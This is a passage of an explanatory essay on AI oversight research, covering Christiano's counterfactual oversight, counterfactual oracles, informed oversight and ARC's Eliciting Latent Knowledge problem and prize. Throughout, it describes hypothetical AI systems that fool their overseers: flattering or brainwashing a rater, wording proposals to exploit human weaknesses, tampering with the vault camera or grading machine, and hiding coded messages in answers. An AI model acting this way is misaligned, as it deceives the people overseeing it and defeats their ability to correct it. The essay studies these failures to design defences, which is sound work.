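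Christiano gives two reasons for not lowering the probability to zero. An overseer who steps in once a century may have forgotten what he is supposed to do, and a weak predictor needs examples. A stronger predictor could rely mostly on other evidence, such as using a person's request to be careful with some boxes to guess what that person would think of a plan to drop them. If the predictor could handle more extreme hypotheticals, Christiano thought, designers might not need a human at all. They could tell it to predict what a man called Bob would say if they had trained him to oversee it. He wrote that this wouldn't change the details much, but it does change how much the designers have to translate, because nothing outside the predictor then determines what Bob's training would have involved or what anybody would have shown him.

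The guarantee depends on keeping the draw secret until Arthur has decided. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano writes that if the learner can't predict the draw, there can't be "any noticeable difference between the training and test data". Write $x$ for everything Arthur can observe or work out when it decides, and $D = 1$ if the draw selects the decision. With a 1% sample, an unpredictable draw is one for which

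$$P(D = 1 \mid x) = 0.01 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(x \mid D = 1) = P(x \mid D = 0).$$

As far as Arthur can tell, the decisions that Hugh rates come from the same mixture as the ones he doesn't. So if Arthur does well on the rated decisions, it must also do well, on average, on the unrated ones. The word "noticeable" matters because the guarantee would fail if Arthur could predict the generator. Still, Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure one. He thinks the procedure is more than most applications require, and values it mainly as evidence that a low-overhead and very robust solution exists.

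### One decision in ten thousand

Suppose Arthur makes 10,000 decisions a year about Hugh's papers, and the draw selects each with 1% probability, so Hugh can expect to rate about 100. If Arthur gets 3% of its decisions wrong, perhaps because it misjudges how Hugh feels about charity appeals, it makes about 300 mistakes and Hugh sees about three. The chance that he sees none is $0.99^{300}$, or roughly 5%. So Hugh will probably see at least one mistake, and his low ratings will teach Arthur to handle later appeals better.

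One of the 10,000 decisions is whether to shred a box of old papers that contains the only copy of a will. Arthur wrongly expects Hugh to approve, and shreds the box. There is a 99% chance that Hugh never reviews this decision. If he reviews it afterwards, the will is already gone, and his rating of 0 can only help with later boxes. The guarantee still holds, because Arthur did not know whether Hugh would review the decision. But it covers only the average rating, which one disaster in 10,000 lowers by at most 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Hugh's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.01, a hundred times larger.

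Sampling therefore suits decisions where a few mistakes do no lasting harm. Hugh could review the selected decisions before Arthur carries them out, as Christiano assumes in Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, but the will would still have only a 1% chance of being saved. For a decision like this, the designers want Arthur to wait for an actual rating. In his original essay on Arbital, Christiano recommends that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if it knows what he wants, so that it will also ask when it only thinks it knows. Someone then has to specify which decisions require consultation. The designers can list particular commands, such as starting the shredder, but a rule that covers everything irreversible relies on a concept of irreversibility that Arthur would have to share.

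### Predictions that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a similar device for a different purpose. It considers an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. It assumes that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that release would earn the oracle the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer.

Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only after an erasure, a rare random event that hides its answer from everybody. An automated system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer. If no erasure happens, the designers switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read what it wrote. Let $F$ be the quantity that people ask about, $o$ the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ a variable that equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

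$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2.$$

The oracle maximises its expected reward by answering $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because it is rewarded only when the answer goes unread.

The difference between $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ and what actually happens can be large. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When an erasure hid the prediction, the companies earned fixed profits, from 0 to 25. When the public could see it, a company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company with a fixed profit of 6 and a prediction of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. More training wouldn't have reduced the error on published predictions, because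 the network had correctly learned to predict what companies earn when the public can't see the prediction.

Arthur is in a similar position under counterfactual oversight, except that it is trained on the decisions people do look at. It treats every decision as if it were one of the few selected, so everything that happens after selection becomes part of the target. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure nobody should ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Likewise, if Hugh telephones Mary whenever the draw selects a decision, Arthur will learn to act on what Hugh thinks after talking to Mary.

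Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated Armstrong's design in machine learning terms and noted its similarity to Christiano's. An erasure means that the designers have selected this episode for training. The oracle learns continually by supervised learning, which adjusts a system to match correct answers, or labels. Wei Dai added that the oracle's output must not influence the label. Approval meets this condition only in part. The designers can hide Arthur's predicted rating until Hugh has entered the real one, but Hugh has to know which action he is rating, and Arthur chose that action.

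Some later designs omit the physical draw. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle with a twin network, a diagram that contains the world as it is and a copy in which nobody reads the answer. The oracle's reward depends only on the copy, so it has no incentive to influence the real world. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model in which the agent works out its answer. This spares users any real erasures, but the designers now have to identify, inside a model, the event of somebody reading an answer. With real erasures, they could leave that to a switch.

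### What the draw settles

Designers can specify a sampled consultation in ordinary computer code. The code draws a random number, saves a record of the decision, sends the record to Hugh's screen and stores what he types. None of it refers to Arthur's world-model, so the code, like the feedback channel, works the same way however that model changes. "If somebody consulted Hugh" now means "if the draw came up", and a physical procedure gives those words their meaning. For an action $a$ with rating $r(a)$, Arthur has to estimate

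$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(a) \mid x, D = 1\,],$$

which is an ordinary forecast about something that sometimes happens. As Christiano notes on Arbital, any useful predictor must be able to make forecasts of this form. Since the draw is independent of everything before it, imagining that it came up doesn't require Arthur to revise its beliefs about Hugh or his letters. For this part of the target, sampling does seem to avoid translation.

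Sampling gives up the imaginary resources that made hypothetical approval attractive, because people must be willing to hold any consultation that might be drawn. Writing about *Abstract approval-direction* on Arbital, Christiano accepts that training data has to come from reflection that somebody actually carries out, such as a week of people working with existing AI systems. He considers it a big open question whether that is enough to judge what a capable AI proposes.

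Random selection makes the rated cases representative, but it doesn't determine what a trained model ends up pursuing. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that a capable system might find a way to tamper with the physical machine that computes its score. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network, doesn't optimise for tampering. He thought the worry belonged with the general problem of what goals a model acquires during training. Wei Dai then pointed out that a model trying to match the label and a model trying to make the grading machine report a match behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so their scores can't distinguish them. Even a model that aims to match the label might do so by changing the label. The designers need a model that ignores its own influence on the label,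 which struck Wei Dai as "a rather unnatural kind of agent", and random selection doesn't make such an agent any more likely.

### When asking changes the answer

A sampled rating can be the wrong thing to act on even if Arthur predicts it perfectly. Suppose a cousin telephones at three in the morning, and Arthur has to choose between putting the call through and letting Hugh sleep. If Arthur woke him to ask, Hugh would say that he might as well take the call now that he was up. So putting the call through is the action Hugh would rate highest if asked, although he would much rather have slept. Asking can also change what Hugh has in mind. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to remind Hugh of his wedding anniversary. Asking Hugh about it would remind him, so he would say that he doesn't need a reminder. Arthur predicts that answer without asking, and so never sends one.

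Philosophers know this problem as the conditional fallacy. Suikkanen's *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* credits Robert Shope with discovering it in 1978. It threatens any account of the form "X is F if and only if, and just because, X would be G in circumstances C", because putting X in those circumstances may change X. Suppose someone defines a red thing as one that would look red to normal observers in good light. A shy chameleon is green when unobserved but turns red whenever anybody looks at it, so the definition counts it as red even while it is green. An account on which Arthur should do whatever Hugh would rate highest if consulted has the same form, and consulting Hugh may change him.

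Suikkanen describes several repairs, which would affect Arthur differently. Crispin Wright's repair applies the equation only where circumstances C actually hold. Approval would then guide only the decisions Hugh reviews, leaving Arthur without a target for about 9,900 of the 10,000. David Lewis's version stipulates that whatever causes the response stays the same in the hypothetical case. Arthur would then have to predict the ratings of a Hugh who keeps the preferences he had just before the question, and somebody would have to say which features of Hugh to hold constant. This would require translation, because those features would have to be found in a model of Hugh.

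Michael Smith's repair, the advice model, suits the case better. It separates the situation in which somebody judges from the situation they judge. Smith's example is a squash player who has lost a match and would hit his opponent if he went to shake hands. A calm, rational version of the player would want to shake hands himself, but would advise the real one to stay away. Similarly, a reviewer can ask Hugh how good it would be to let him sleep, supposing that nobody had woken him. Chameleons can't give advice, as Suikkanen points out, but Hugh can. Suikkanen also describes a case in which the advice model fails for people. Nicholas Southwood bases morality on the rules that perfectly rational people would agree to live by, but such people can agree only on how they will live themselves, not on how we will. Ratings avoid this problem because Hugh can rate an action for a situation that he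 isn't in.

This repair is easy under sampling, because Hugh is given the instruction to ignore the effects of the question in English, and Arthur only has to predict how he responds to it. For an imagined consultation, Arthur would have to interpret the instruction. The repair still depends on how well Hugh can imagine the situation as it would be if the question had not disturbed it, which he can probably do for a telephone call.

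The designers could instead delay the question until morning to avoid waking anyone. But by then Arthur has acted, and the action may have changed Hugh. Christiano considered this problem in a discussion of the design. Suppose that flattering Hugh raises all his later ratings by 0.2, but that Hugh, flattered or not, always rates a plain report 0.1 above flattery. An agent that maximized his rating would flatter him, because flattery gains 0.2 and the plain report only 0.1. Arthur makes the plain report because it compares how Hugh would rate both actions in the same state, and Hugh rates the plain report higher in either state.

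This protection fails if the action would reverse Hugh's preferences. Suppose Hugh would give brainwashing 0.1 and doing nothing 0.9, but a brainwashed Hugh would swap the two ratings. If Arthur thinks there is a probability $p$ that it will brainwash him, it expects a rating of $0.1 + 0.8p$ for brainwashing and $0.9 - 0.8p$ for doing nothing. Brainwashing has the higher expected rating whenever $p$ is above one half, so Arthur's belief that it will brainwash Hugh can lead it to do so. Christiano proposed defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action didn't happen. A review before the action comes close to this, but it also wakes Hugh up. Designers may have to time the review according to whether the question or the action is more likely to disturb the overseer.

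### The vault door

Asking Hugh to rate an action requires describing it to him. Suppose Arthur controls the doors of a bank that Hugh manages, and at closing time it considers sending a series of signals to the motors of the vault door while Mary is still inside. Hugh approves if a reviewer calls this "secure the vault", but he is appalled if the reviewer calls the same signals "lock Mary in for the night". Both descriptions are true, so there is no single answer to how Hugh would rate the action until someone chooses a description.

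The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes this point about medical consent in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001). She argues that consent is a propositional attitude. Like belief, it is always directed at some description of a thing. Such attitudes are referentially opaque, so a person can consent to something under one description and not under another. A patient's consent to a proposal therefore doesn't automatically extend to its logical implications, its causal consequences or its more specific aspects. O'Neill says that someone who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news.

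O'Neill asks what makes a treatment permissible, whereas Arthur only needs a score for each action. That score still depends on how the action is described. If $d$ is a procedure that turns one of Arthur's actions into something Hugh can read, then Arthur is maximising $V(d(a))$, and two choices of $d$ can give two different agents. Choosing $d$ already involves translation, because to produce the words "lock Mary in", the procedure has to find Mary in Arthur's model of the bank, establish that she is behind the door, and express this in terms that Hugh understands. This means applying the map $c$, which goes from the AI's world-model to the human's, to the circumstances and effects of one action. Even for one action, the designers can't know in advance which facts Hugh would care about, such as where Mary is or what the fire regulations require.

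Showing Hugh the raw motor signals could avoid translation, but he couldn't judge them. Dividing the action into smaller pieces doesn't make it easier for him to judge. Christiano allows that a single bit sent to a motor could count as an action, and smaller actions each leave less room for a trick. But Hugh has no opinion about a bit, or about a robot moving its foot a few inches, until somebody tells him where the robot is going.

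Sampling partly avoids the need to translate Arthur's concepts, because a real review can include real evidence. The designers could attach footage from the same six cameras to every sampled decision. Hugh would recognise Mary in the footage, doing the translation himself, so nobody would have to define "Mary" for Arthur. An imagined consultation has no footage, so Arthur would have to predict both what the cameras would have shown and what Hugh would have thought of it. Either way, Hugh's evidence leaves out whatever the cameras miss, including things that Arthur may know.

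Giving Hugh more detail is not a general solution. O'Neill writes that patients already receive more information and fine print than anyone has time for. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that consent can't be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. A more reasonable standard is to count a description as good enough if no further true detail would change Hugh's rating. "Secure the vault" would meet this standard on most evenings, but not tonight. Applying the standard requires some way to find the missing details that would matter and state them in Hugh's language, though it doesn't require a complete description of anything.

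### Descriptions that win

Arthur's search makes bad descriptions more dangerous than they would be if chosen at random. Suppose Hugh misunderstands one description in a million so badly that he rates a terrible action above every good one. If Arthur considers ten actions, it will almost certainly not encounter such a case. If it considers ten million, and the errors are independent, it has about a 99.995% chance of finding at least one. It then takes that action because it has the highest rating, even if Arthur has no wish to deceive Hugh.

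Christiano describes the problem in *In defense of maximization*. On Arbital he writes that the "best" action may be one that the overseer misunderstands, and that the most persuasive argument for an action may exploit human weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely viewing a proposal could compromise Hugh's computer and give Arthur control of the ratings. A hypothetical Hugh is safer in one respect, because no real person reads the harmful proposal, but this also means that nobody can notice if Arthur has begun to favour strangely worded plans. With sampling, the real Hugh might notice, unless the first such plan he reads overwhelms him.

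Readers of the original proposal raised a stark version of this objection. If a simulated Hugh rates every possible sequence of actions, the search will find one whose description brainwashes him into approving it. Christiano answered that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes the actions, so that he can see through most of its proposals, and that the designers can strengthen Hugh as Arthur improves. He conceded that even a dumb process will eventually find proposals that Hugh judges badly if it searches far enough. He also observed that the damage comes from describing such a sequence to Hugh, and that Arthur may do no harm by carrying it out. This is only mildly reassuring, because we can't infer what the sequence will do from a brainwashed Hugh's rating.

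Most of Christiano's other defences are ways to give Hugh an advantage over Arthur. On Arbital, he suggests that AI systems about as capable as Arthur could help Hugh find misunderstandings and the strongest objections to a proposal. Hugh could also moderate an argument between two agents with rival proposals, instead of judging a single description. The agent arguing against locking the vault would probably mention Mary's predicament, because it would help its case. Somewhat weaker systems could look for flaws in the rating process beforehand, which matters most for a proposal that would do irreversible harm as soon as Hugh saw it.

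The remaining defence is to limit the search. If Arthur's internal steps are themselves approval-directed, Hugh can refuse to approve any step that looks for ways to exploit him, even if that step would lead to a higher rating. Christiano regards whether an agent can be organised this way as the biggest open question, and accepts that at some level the agent must fall back on simple routines that nobody rates. Hugh would also need a description of each internal step, and a description such as "compare alternative wordings" could fit either an honest attempt at clarity or a search for the phrase that fools him.

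## What "informed" means: giving the overseer the AI's knowledge

Most ways to fool Hugh work because Arthur knows something that Hugh doesn't. Informed approval deals with this by definition, but "informed" could mean that Hugh has every relevant fact, including those nobody has discovered, or only the relevant facts that Arthur knows. Nobody could tell Hugh undiscovered facts, but Arthur's knowledge already exists, so the designers would only have to find a way to pass it on.

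### Two boxes and a diamond

Christiano argues that it is enough for the overseer to know what the AI knows. In *Abstract approval-direction*, on Arbital, he imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People could find out which box it is if they reflected for long enough. But to make the AI choose well, they only need to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows and how long it has to think.

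Suppose Arthur has weighed the boxes, and the readings make it 80% likely that the diamond is in the left one. If Hugh has seen the readings too, he rates taking the left box at 0.8 and taking the right box at 0.2. If Hugh knew where the diamond was, he would rate one box at 1 and the other at 0, but Arthur couldn't tell in advance which would get the 1. Write $e$ for Arthur's evidence and $r_{\text{all}}$ for the rating of a Hugh who knows everything. Then

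$$\mathbb{E}[\,r_{\text{all}}(\text{left}) \mid e\,] = P(\text{diamond in left box} \mid e) = 0.8.$$

Arthur takes the left box in both cases, so nobody has to define the all-knowing Hugh. But if Hugh knows less than Arthur, Arthur can choose the wrong box. Suppose the right-hand box is labeled "diamond", and Arthur knows the label is fake. If Hugh has seen only the label, he might rate that box at 0.9. Arthur would predict this rating correctly and take the right-hand box.

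Christiano concludes that to rate an action well enough to guide an AI, he needs to know everything the AI knows, "and nothing more". He thinks this makes an enormous difference to whether anyone can define $V$. He also thinks it turns a very speculative proposal into one that people could build with existing methods, because real people with AI assistants could then supply the ratings.

"Nothing more" limits how much Hugh has to know, but not which subjects he may need to know about. If Arthur chooses an action because of chemistry that no chemist has worked out, Hugh needs to know that chemistry too, or at least how it bears on the action. Hugh also has to be told more as Arthur learns more.

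### Cleverer than the agent, but less informed

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the requirement more formally. An agent produces an output $y$ and receives a rating $R(y)$ from an overseer, who wants the agent to do its best at making $U(y)$ high, where $U$ measures how good the output really is by the overseer's standards. The agent has the right incentive if $R(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to the agent. Roughly, this means that the agent can't foresee any error in the rating:

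$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\,U(y) - R(y)\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every } y \text{ it could produce.}$$

Hugh's ratings of the boxes meet this condition if he has seen the weights. If he has seen only the forged label, Arthur can predict that Hugh's rating of the right-hand box will be 0.7 too high.

An overseer can fail the condition even if he is much more intelligent than the agent, because the agent may have had thoughts that he hasn't. Suppose the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands in part of its answer. The overseer wants partial answers that belong to some complete solution. He can solve the puzzle himself, but most of his solutions won't match the agent's partial answer, so he can't tell whether it belongs to a complete one. Or suppose he wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages. If he can't detect hidden messages, he has to give every picture the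 same score, and the agent has no reason to leave the messages out.

A commenter on the page points out that the Sudoku-solving agent can justify its fragment by showing the rest of the solution, which the overseer can easily reward. The picture case is different because a short proof can show that a picture isn't clean, but not that it is. Real decisions will usually have arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs a way to get the arguments against an action from the agent proposing it. If the overseer rewards the agent for useful information, an agent that also chooses the actions will choose ones that give it a lot to reveal.

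Letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts as well as its output would give him all the information the agent used. But Arbital notes that he would have to understand something about the agent's mental architecture, and calls for a solution that assumes less. Hugh can't read a belief from a few million numbers inside Arthur the way he reads a box's weight from a dial, because somebody would first have to tell him what the numbers represent.

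### The diamond in the vault

Christiano later made this problem the focus of his work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation he founded. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI that protects a diamond. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery, which the AI controls as follows:

1. A predictor takes what the camera has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and generates the video that the camera would record next.
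2. People watch predicted videos and judge how good the results look.
3. Another model learns to predict those judgements.
4. A search procedure looks for the actions whose predicted video would get the best judgement.

This is close to an approval-directed agent, except that people have to rate the predicted result of an action instead of the action itself, because the better plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. The search might therefore find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

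The predictor must represent the trick somehow, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. People don't know that the diamond is no longer in the room, but anybody could understand that fact. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on a vault's owner installing sensors faster than the vault's AI can defeat them. Christiano has also remarked that it would be strange to need new physical sensors to get information the model already has.

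"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" favors asking the model through a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without learning how the trick works.

To study how a reporter might go wrong, they suppose that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The human's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. A direct translator finds the diamond among those points and reports which of the human's categories its location falls under. A human simulator uses only the actions and the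 predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If someone has stolen the diamond and faked the video, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well.

"What the AI knows" is hard to define, so Christiano and colleagues look for signs of knowledge and don't offer a formal definition. One sign is that some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks whether the diamond is there and improves the AI's predictions. They count a reporter as failing only when the question is straightforward, the answer is clearly wrong and the AI evidently had the means to give a better one.

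### Two ways to answer a question

Christiano has also expressed the difference between the two reporters in symbols. He gives the human a world-model $W = (S, P, \Omega, O)$:

- $S$ is the set of possible trajectories, each a complete sequence of events described in the human's concepts. An individual trajectory is $s$.
- $P$ is a probability distribution over $S$. It captures both what the human expects to find in the world and how the human expects things to behave.
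- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, such as videos. An individual observation is $\omega$.
- $O$ is a function from $S$ to $\Omega$ that gives the observation each trajectory would produce.

The AI has a world-model of the same form, $W' = (S', P', \Omega, O')$. Its trajectories, probabilities and account of how events produce videos may all differ from the human's. Only $\Omega$ is the same, because both can watch the same videos. Finally, a function called Answer takes a question $q$ in ordinary language and a probability distribution over the human's trajectories, and returns the answer that fits. An idealised human who has seen $\omega$ replies

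$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big).$$

The human considers every course of events that would have produced this video, weighs them by how plausible they are, and answers accordingly. The reply that the designers want is

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c\big(P'(s' \mid O'(s') = \omega)\big)\big).$$

Here the AI makes the inference, using everything in its world-model. The translation $c$, a map from $S'$ to $S$, then turns the AI's conclusions into the human's terms. The translation might group small parts into objects or sort plants into the categories people use.

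HumanAnswer also connects the two world-models, but indirectly. Christiano writes this indirect mapping as

$$c^*(s') = P\big(s \mid O(s) = O'(s')\big).$$

The translation $c^*$ starts from a state of the AI's model, generates the video that state would produce, and returns what a human would infer from the video alone. Defining $c^*$ doesn't require finding any human concept inside the AI, because only a video passes between the AI's model and the human's. This makes it the kind of shortcut that approval-direction seemed to offer. Its weakness is that it gives two different states the same translation whenever they produce the same video.

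These functions can also define approval if we let $q$ be "How good is this plan?" HumanAnswer then gives the uninformed rating, which Hugh bases on the evidence he can see, and IntendedAnswer gives the informed one. This is an interpretation of Christiano's formulas, not a claim he makes, and it fits imperfectly because someone who informs Hugh might teach him new concepts, whereas $c$ keeps only what his existing concepts can express. In Christiano's example, the AI's model contains bacteria and the human's doesn't, so the translation leaves them out and Alice seems to fall ill at random. Whether a translation with such gaps would be good enough is a separate question. But if the interpretation is right, the definition of informed approval contains $c$.

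### A plan that fools the camera

Suppose Arthur runs the vault and has two plans. Plan A leaves the diamond safe with probability 0.1, but makes sure that the camera shows a diamond whatever happens. Plan B leaves it safe with probability 0.7, and the camera shows what is really there. Hugh can't follow either plan, so he goes by the video, and whatever it shows he thinks is 99.9% likely to be true. His rating of a plan is the probability that the diamond is safe. Arthur's world-model distinguishes four outcomes:

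| Plan | What happens in Arthur's model | Probability | Rating using $c$ | Rating using $c^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Diamond safe, camera shows it | 0.1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| A | Diamond gone, camera shows it anyway | 0.9 | 0 | 0.999 |
| B | Diamond safe, camera shows it | 0.7 | 1 | 0.999 |
| B | Diamond gone, camera shows an empty pedestal | 0.3 | 0 | 0.001 |

The uninformed rating of plan A is 0.999, because Hugh sees the same video in both of its outcomes. For plan B it is

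$$0.7 \times 0.999 + 0.3 \times 0.001 = 0.6996,$$

or about 0.70. So Arthur chooses plan A, and will probably lose the diamond. With the translated ratings, plan A gets 0.1, plan B gets 0.7, and Arthur chooses plan B. Arthur could have foreseen that Hugh's rating of plan A was about 0.9 too high, so the rating isn't an efficient estimate relative to Arthur.

General suspicion of the video wouldn't help Hugh much. If he thinks the video has a probability $t$ of being right, he rates plan A at $t$ and plan B at $0.7t + 0.3(1 - t)$, which is $0.3 + 0.4t$. So his ratings favour the tampering in plan A whenever $t$ is above one half. Counterfactual oversight doesn't help either if Hugh's footage comes from the same camera. He needs to know that plan A in particular makes the video misleading.

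### Why ratings don't settle what a model learns

Designers might hope to get $c$ without writing it down, by training a reporter on questions that people can answer. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot, and train the reporter on people's answers. They would then hope that the reporter also answers correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault.

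But a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers whenever people understand what happened, so training only on such cases can't distinguish them. Which one the designers get depends on what sort of function training tends to find.

In Christiano's formulas, HumanAnswer requires the two world-models, while IntendedAnswer also requires $c$, which might be complicated. If training favours simpler functions, it could therefore favour the human simulator. Christiano describes this argument as somewhat shaky. One weakness is that the complexity $c$ adds might be offset, because a system that has the AI's world-model and $c$ already has most of what it needs to reconstruct the human's world-model.

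How hard it is to give the overseer the AI's knowledge depends largely on how differently the AI thinks. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that represents atoms where people see solid objects, and another that makes long-range forecasts from principles about society that never mention an individual person. They worry most about messier mismatches, in which parts of the AI's model match no concept a person would recognise. When they wrote, large language models seemed to contain some recognisable structures and a great deal that nobody could interpret. The shared concepts that Wentworth and Lorell point to are a reason to expect a closer match.

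*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* ("ELK" is short for eliciting latent knowledge) argues that a human simulator need not want to please people. It describes a reporter that learns to reason about the evidence for itself, much as a person would, because this is easier than learning to read the predictor. Such a reporter gets the hard questions wrong because it never learned how to answer them, not because it is hiding anything. Similarly, Arthur could end up acting on uninformed approval without any tendency to deceive Hugh.

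Mistakes in the ratings make this problem worse. Suppose Hugh labels 10,000 past plans and in 20 of them fails to notice that someone has swapped the diamond for a fake. A perfect direct translator's answers will differ from his labels in those 20 cases, while a perfect human simulator will make the same mistakes and match every label. Any procedure that adjusts the reporter to match the labels will therefore favor the human simulator. More labels of the same quality don't help, because they only add more examples of Hugh's mistakes.

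Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage from bad labels. The designers could penalise an answer only when a human is confident that some alternative is better. They could train an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be mistaken, so that people decline to label doubtful cases. They could also use methods that need less data. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will probably leave no errors in the set. Yudkowsky has treated bad labels as the main obstacle for sufficiently powerful AI, but Christiano and colleagues think this problem is easier to address than the question of what training would produce if every label were right.

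### Better-informed labels

Their method works like a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would produce a bad reporter. The situation can be unlikely as long as it is possible, because they want a strategy that works however the predictor thinks. Several of the builder's proposals are attempts to create an informed overseer in practice, by giving people more knowledge before they label anything.

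One proposal has a person operate the vault and try to fool another person who is watching. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator's labels are then correct in cases where the observer's would be wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons with human concepts but searches more thoroughly than the observer, so it also finds number 9. This reporter matches the operator's labels perfectly, but would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

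The builder then uses AI assistants to help people understand such facts. The assistants are assumed, for the sake of argument, to be honest. The breaker replies that gradient descent, which trained the predictor, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process people can follow. A network that predicts how a protein folds might take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why. Human understanding would then lag behind the AI's, unless people used far more computation than a competitor who didn't try to keep up that understanding.

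The last proposal of this kind is to have people adopt the best available world-model wholesale. A method called imitative generalisation searches for the change to people's beliefs that would most improve their predictions. But the model that predicts best may not use the concept of a diamond. People who adopted it could forecast every frame of the video and still not know how to tell from the model whether the diamond was there. Hugh would then have all of the AI's information and remain uninformed, because nobody had translated it. Christiano and colleagues think that people who could inspect the model might eventually recognise how it corresponds to ordinary things, perhaps after a few years of work, but they couldn't say how people would know they had found the right correspondence.

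### Telling the two reporters apart from the inside

If both reporters give the same answers in training, the designers can still try to distinguish them by how they work. The simplest idea is to penalise complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking while a direct translator only has to locate a few concepts. But as AI systems grow, the translation may become more complex while the model of human thinking stays the same size, so the translator could eventually become more complex than the simulator. To count the people in a room, for example, a translator might have to work upwards from fields to atoms, then to molecules and then to bodies.

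Penalizing computation looks more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a direct translator can look the answer up, while a human simulator has to infer it from the video. The penalty fails if the simulator can answer the training questions with little computation. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of questions is hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage, and they considered this one of the more hopeful lines of research.

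Another penalty uses the order of events inside the predictor, which computes the video last. It penalizes a reporter that waits for the video, because the diamond's fate should be available earlier. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. Rigging the camera settles that people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter under pressure to answer early therefore does best by reporting what people will believe.

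The designers could also look for suspicious patterns across many cases. If two situations were nearly identical, but the trick was obvious in one and well hidden in the other, a human simulator would report tampering only in the first. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which comparisons people will make and adjusts its answers to pass. The authors weren't sure that such a reporter could always do this with little computation, and thought some consistency test might still favor the translator.

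### The prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to play the builder. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded \$274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes of between \$5,000 and \$20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of \$1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample that ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main families of winning proposals.

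One winning idea was to require continuity. Suppose a robber raises a false picture in front of the camera faster each time, in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the picture goes up between two frames of the video. The theft is almost the same as on the ninth attempt, so the direct translator's answer hardly changes, but the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". In Christiano's notation, $c$ sends neighbouring states of the AI's model to neighbouring states of the human's, and $c^*$ sometimes doesn't. But this requirement needs a definition of "neighbouring" inside the AI. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" hugely changes the world they describe, even though the stored text is almost the same.

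Another popular proposal rewarded the reporter for giving answers that help a second AI with tasks such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should help, whereas a human simulator's answers leave out whatever the camera missed. But a reporter can also hide information in answers nobody can check. If asked about the far side of the Moon, it could make up details that serve as a code for the second AI. Designers can ban questions that remote, but whenever people suspect tampering, the video will leave many nearer facts uncertain, and the reporter could use those in the same way.

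The Alignment Research Center found that most entrants had converged on approaches it had already considered. So many people failed to find a guaranteed method that their failure is evidence that one is hard to find. It isn't evidence that a direct translator would be hard to obtain in practice, because a counterexample needs only one conceivable predictor. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that even the simple strategy of training on easy questions would often work. Only experiments on trained models can show how often. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

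### From translation to mechanisms

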